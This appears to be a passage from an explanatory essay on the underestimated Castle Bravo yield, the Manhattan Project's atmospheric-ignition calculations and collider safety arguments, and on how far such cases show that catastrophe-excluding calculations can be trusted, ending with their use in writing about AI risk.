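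Other considerations favour the finding. A modern calculation can use far better measurements of the lithium reactions than existed in 1954. The result also contradicted an explanation in Los Alamos's own documents, which makes it less likely that the researchers simply found what they expected.

There seems to be no published rebuttal of the paper, and no recalculation from outside the two weapons laboratories. The journal's website has listed three articles that cite it. Mark Chadwick told Spivey that the response to the collection had been overwhelmingly positive, but he was one of its organisers and was describing the whole set of papers. Because the detailed work is classified, most readers could not have checked the Bravo result, so the lack of criticism is only weak evidence that it is right.

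Whatever the cause, the predicted most probable yield was far too low. Bravo is probably still a failure of model, since a poor equation of state for a particular material is a fault in applying physics to the case. Calculation error is also possible. Ord and colleagues count errors from approximating continuous equations on a computer's grid as calculation errors, and Bates and Chadwick allow for unspecified "deficiencies" in the calculations before the test. Nothing in Bates and Chadwick's paper suggests that the underlying theory was wrong.

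However, lithium-7 was probably not the main cause, even though that explanation lasted for most of 70 years. The jump in the estimated cross section made it plausible but didn't show how much energy the reaction had contributed. The evidence against the lithium-7 explanation is now fairly strong, but the equation-of-state explanation is still only a guess.

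## What Bravo shows about calculations that rule out catastrophe

Ord uses Bravo to question an earlier calculation. In 1942, three years before the first nuclear explosion, American physicists asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it could not. But scientists in the same weapons programme later underestimated Bravo's yield, and Ord doubts that calculations of that kind were reliable enough to risk everyone's life on.

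### Atmospheric ignition

The question arose at Berkeley, California, where J. Robert Oppenheimer had gathered a small group of theoretical physicists for the summer. One of them, Edward Teller, was working on a fusion bomb, in which a fission explosion would heat deuterium until it fused. He realised that the same heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding nitrogen enough to make it fuse too, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he worked through the problem, found ignition "incredibly unlikely" and soon persuaded Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller later had Emil Konopinski study it in more detail.

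Fusion in air can sustain itself only if it supplies energy faster than radiation removes it, so the safety margin is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain. Fusion gives energy to nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons in collisions. The electrons radiate energy as they swerve past nuclei, and this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a 1946 report, which remained classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Where they lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that any two that touched would react, which gave a cross section of 2 barns. Later measurements suggest that the true value probably never exceeds 1 barn. They also assumed that every fusion released 17.7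 MeV, more than most of the possible reactions would. Even so, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety margin fell from a factor of thousands at lower temperatures to only 1.6 at about 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees.

A bomb would also have to heat a region of air large enough to trap the particles that fusion releases, the most energetic of which travel about 57 metres. By a rough calculation, heating the nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take about 18,000 megatons, more than a thousand times Bravo's yield. A different reaction, which turns two nitrogen nuclei into carbon and oxygen, needs a radius of only about 7 metres because its products stop sooner. The same calculation then gives about 33 megatons, only a little over twice Bravo's yield. However, the calculation leaves out the energy that would go into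 electrons, radiation and the expansion of the air, so it underestimates the yield needed. The carbon-oxygen reaction also releases less energy per fusion, so its safety margin is higher than 1.6.

The abstract, most of which appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, describes a further safeguard, which is that in a very large hot region the radiation would take still more energy from the electrons on its way out. But the report ends without excluding some more complicated way for the air to burn. It warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. It also calls for more work on the subject because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

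In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at Livermore, published a more general analysis. They found that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium as they contain, and a 20-million-megaton bomb to start the reaction.

### Bethe's certainty and Ord's doubt

Bethe told Horgan he had been completely certain that the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, would not ignite the atmosphere. His only worry was that a component he had helped design might fail. Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, reportedly gave the writer Pearl Buck a figure for the risk in 1959. Horgan reports it as slightly less than one in three million, and Nautilus as less than three in a million, about nine times higher. Nautilus also casts doubt on how much of the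 interview took place, since many of the quotations match Compton's memoir almost word for word. Bethe rejected the idea of odds: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

In the notation of Ord and colleagues, Bethe was saying that P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) could still be higher. He had good reason to trust the argument, because physicists understood the electric repulsion between nuclei very well. But he also recalled that in 1942 the group had thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, and it turned out to be very difficult. Teller also expressed some doubt, writing to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a fusion bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was promoting the fusion bomb at the time, so he had a motive to say this.

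Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously, but points out that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review. They also wanted the bomb to work, which could have biased them. He suggests that a second team should have analysed the problem independently and a "red team" should have looked for the best arguments against going ahead.

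Some writers have judged the scientists more harshly, and others more kindly. Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's technology-policy centre CSET, wrote that the scientists did the calculations only after Trinity. Bethe's account contradicts this, and Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an essay replying to Ord, praises the episode as an example of care during a wartime race. The essay is right that the scientists checked, but Ord objects that nobody independent reviewed their work.

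### Whether the two calculations belong together

In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, Ord describes atmospheric ignition and lithium-7 as the two major thermonuclear calculations made at Berkeley that summer. The physicists got the first right and the second wrong. Ord says this does not make the risk of ignition 50 percent, but he considers calculations with that record too unreliable to stake humanity's future on.

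The history does not support such a close pairing. The Berkeley group did discuss lithium. According to Invention & Technology's *What Edward Teller Did*, Konopinski proposed using tritium as well as deuterium, and thought that reactions with lithium might produce it inside the bomb. Teller later recalled in Time's *The Work of Many Men* that the tritium suggestion was "a mere guess" at the time. But the group was not forecasting Bravo's yield. Los Alamos made that forecast in 1953 and 1954, for a device nobody had conceived of in 1942.

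In the summer of 1942 the group did make a mistaken thermonuclear judgement, the one Bethe recalled about deuterium. Teller's first fusion design depended on igniting deuterium, and the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) recounts how later calculations kept showing that the design would fail. This error is a better comparison for the ignition calculation than Bravo is, since the same people made both judgements at about the same time. It also makes the danger look smaller, because the group had overestimated how easily fusion starts, and an error in that direction would make ignition of the air seem more likely than it was.

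In his 2022 text, Ord makes a more defensible comparison. He writes that American scientists had worked much longer on the Bravo calculation than on atmospheric ignition, and knew more about fusion by then, yet still made a serious mistake. He argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1 percent, and that Bravo makes it hard to believe that it was. His argument does not depend on both calculations coming from the same people or the same summer, but it assumes that they could fail in similar ways and by similar amounts.

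### How large an error would have mattered

A reader commenting on a 2020 review of *The Precipice* recalled seeing a 1943 study that gave a safety margin of about ten million, and asked how an error like Bravo's could threaten a margin that large. The table divides several margins by 2.5, the ratio of Bravo's yield to the most common forecast.

| Safety margin | Margin after an error of 2.5 | Would losses still exceed gains? |
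|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (lowest in the 1946 report) | 0.64 | No |
| 3.2 (the same case with a cross section of 1 barn) | 1.3 | Yes, narrowly |
| 1,000 | 400 | Yes |
| 10 million | 4 million | Yes |

An error of Bravo's size would therefore overturn only the 1946 report's worst case, which already combined an unreachable temperature with exaggerated reaction rates.

Still, the error in the yield may be smaller than the errors that caused it, because a bomb can burn only the fuel it contains, which limits how far its yield can exceed the forecast. The estimated cross section for making tritium from lithium-7 rose more than sixfold in 1954, and an error that large would exceed a margin of 3.2. The 1946 calculation assumed the largest plausible cross section for nitrogen, which guarded against underestimating it. The calculation was more vulnerable to an omitted source of energy or an overestimated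 rate of cooling, and errors of that kind have no typical size.

We also can't infer from Bravo alone how often such calculations fail. Ord and others chose it because the forecast was wrong, and they could have found one wrong forecast whether weapons scientists erred half the time or once in ten thousand. To measure the rate, we would need all the comparable forecasts, including the forgotten ones. Ivy Mike's designers used one of the best computers of the day to predict a yield of 7 megatons, according to Physics Today's *Author clarifies credit for H-bomb calculations* (2015). The actual yield was 10.4 megatons, about 1.5 times as much. Mike and the five Castle devices that had February forecasts make six cases. The forecasts for Bravo, Romeo and Koon were off by more than a factor of two, Union's was borderline, and those for Mike and Nectar were closer.

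That record is bad, but it consists of best estimates for new designs, which can be too high or too low. The ignition calculation set a limit, with doubtful assumptions chosen to make ignition look more likely. Its closest counterpart for Bravo is the designers' upper limit on the yield, which was roughly right even though their best estimate was far too low.

### Particle colliders

Colliders offer a closer test of Ord's argument, because physicists have published detailed calculations of the danger and other people have found faults in them. One concern was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance containing a third type of quark as well as the two in ordinary nuclei. If strange matter were more stable than normal matter, a small clump of it, called a strangelet, might convert the whole Earth into strange matter.

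In 1999 Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and a colleague used cosmic rays, fast particles from space, to put an upper limit on the risk that a collider would make dangerous strangelets. Cosmic rays collide with one another in open space, so if a collider could make such strangelets, those collisions should make them too. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow the strangelets down, and newly forming stars would absorb them and be destroyed. Astronomers would then see more exploding stars than they do. From the number they do see, the physicists calculated a risk below two in a billion per year of collider operation.

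Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of an error in modelling or calculation, P(not-A) is about 0.3 percent. P(X|not-A) would then have to be below about one in 1.5 million for the possibility of a flaw to add less risk than the stated limit. The physicist Adrian Kent did find small mistakes in how different versions of the paper stated the probabilities.

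Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a more serious flaw in 2005, five years after RHIC began running. The safety case relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies despite billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. But people can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would observe a surviving Earth even if such disasters were common. To correct for this, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

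Ord and colleagues cite this as a proven flaw in an important safety argument, and they are right that experts had missed it. But the corrected limit was far lower than the original one, so the argument's conclusion still held even though the argument was unsound. This is evidence that P(not-A), the probability that an argument is unsound, is fairly high, and that P(X|not-A), the probability of catastrophe if it is unsound, is low.

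The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, changed more often. As Johnson recounts, physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC might. CERN argued in a 2003 report that any black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process nobody had observed. A pioneer of the theory questioned it the next year, and CERN commissioned new work.

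Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published the result in 2008. They argued first that several physical theories predict that black holes evaporate rapidly. Second, if those theories are wrong and black holes last, such black holes should also keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped, and the Earth has survived. Third, they considered black holes that are both stable and neutral. In some versions of the physics, these would take longer to consume the Earth than it will otherwise last. In the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that astronomers still observe.

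Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers part of the risk left if the previous one fails, but they still want further support. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If P(not-A) is one in 10,000, which they consider generous, P(X|not-A) must be below 0.15 percent. They think it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument.

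Physicists would answer with evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused a vast number of similar collisions, many at far higher energies than any machine can reach, without destroying the Moon or stars. The comparison is imperfect because cosmic rays hit a body at rest and their products usually fly on through it, while a collider's products may move slowly enough to stay. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop fast particles, so their survival is stronger evidence. It also avoids much of Tegmark and Bostrom's objection, since people on Earth could exist and observe the sky even if distant white dwarfs had been destroyed.

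This evidence would remain largely convincing if a detail of the black-hole theory were wrong, so a P(X|not-A) below 0.15 percent seems reasonable for black holes. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, went further and called the reviews "a foregone conclusion" because the cosmic-ray argument counters every new speculation. Johnson takes the remark as a possible sign of bias, and all five members of CERN's last safety group did come from its theory division. But people with an interest in the answer can still have strong evidence for it. Bravo's designers had no natural record of this kind to check their forecast against. Neither did the Berkeley group, since nothing in the Earth's history was known to have heated the air as a nuclear explosion would.

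### Bravo in writing about AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence use Bravo as a warning about things that experts fail to foresee. One example is *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger of AI smarter than humans, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It describes the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi built under the stands of a Chicago sports ground in 1942. He let the reaction double every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, then shut it down as planned. He was safe because he understood the process in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Bravo to show that he could have been wrong, since an unknown effect that sped up the reaction might have contaminated the city. They argue that people understand AI far less well than Fermi understood his reactor.

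Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) opens with Bravo and pairs it with the nitrogen calculation, as Ord does. Nielsen treats Bravo as an example of a deadly possibility "latent in nature" that outstanding scientists missed. He expects highly capable AI to uncover such possibilities much faster than people can prepare for them. He thinks making the AI obedient would not solve this, because the danger lies in what anyone with a deep enough understanding of the world could do.

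Both works repeat the lithium-7 explanation, although Bates and Chadwick had published a contrary result in 2024. The correction matters more here than for Ord's general point, which requires only that the forecast was wrong. If the designers' main error was misjudging how far the fuel would compress, they misestimated a process they already knew about, and Bravo would be a poor example of an unforeseen mechanism.

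The arithmetic of tiny probabilities matters less for AI, because the published estimates of catastrophe are mostly "very far from tiny", as *Big Bang, Low Bar* puts it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10 percent, thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed, and would put the risk at 2 percent if it were. The overall estimate is then 6 percent, so allowing for error lowers the estimate by less than half. The thousandfold increase in *Probing the Improbable* would apply only if someone claimed to have calculated a tiny chance, such as one in a billion, that a particular AI system would cause disaster.

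The warning about unforeseen mechanisms still applies to AI, since a risk assessment can cover only the dangers its writers have thought of. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is a better example of this than Bravo, because nobody disputes what he left out.
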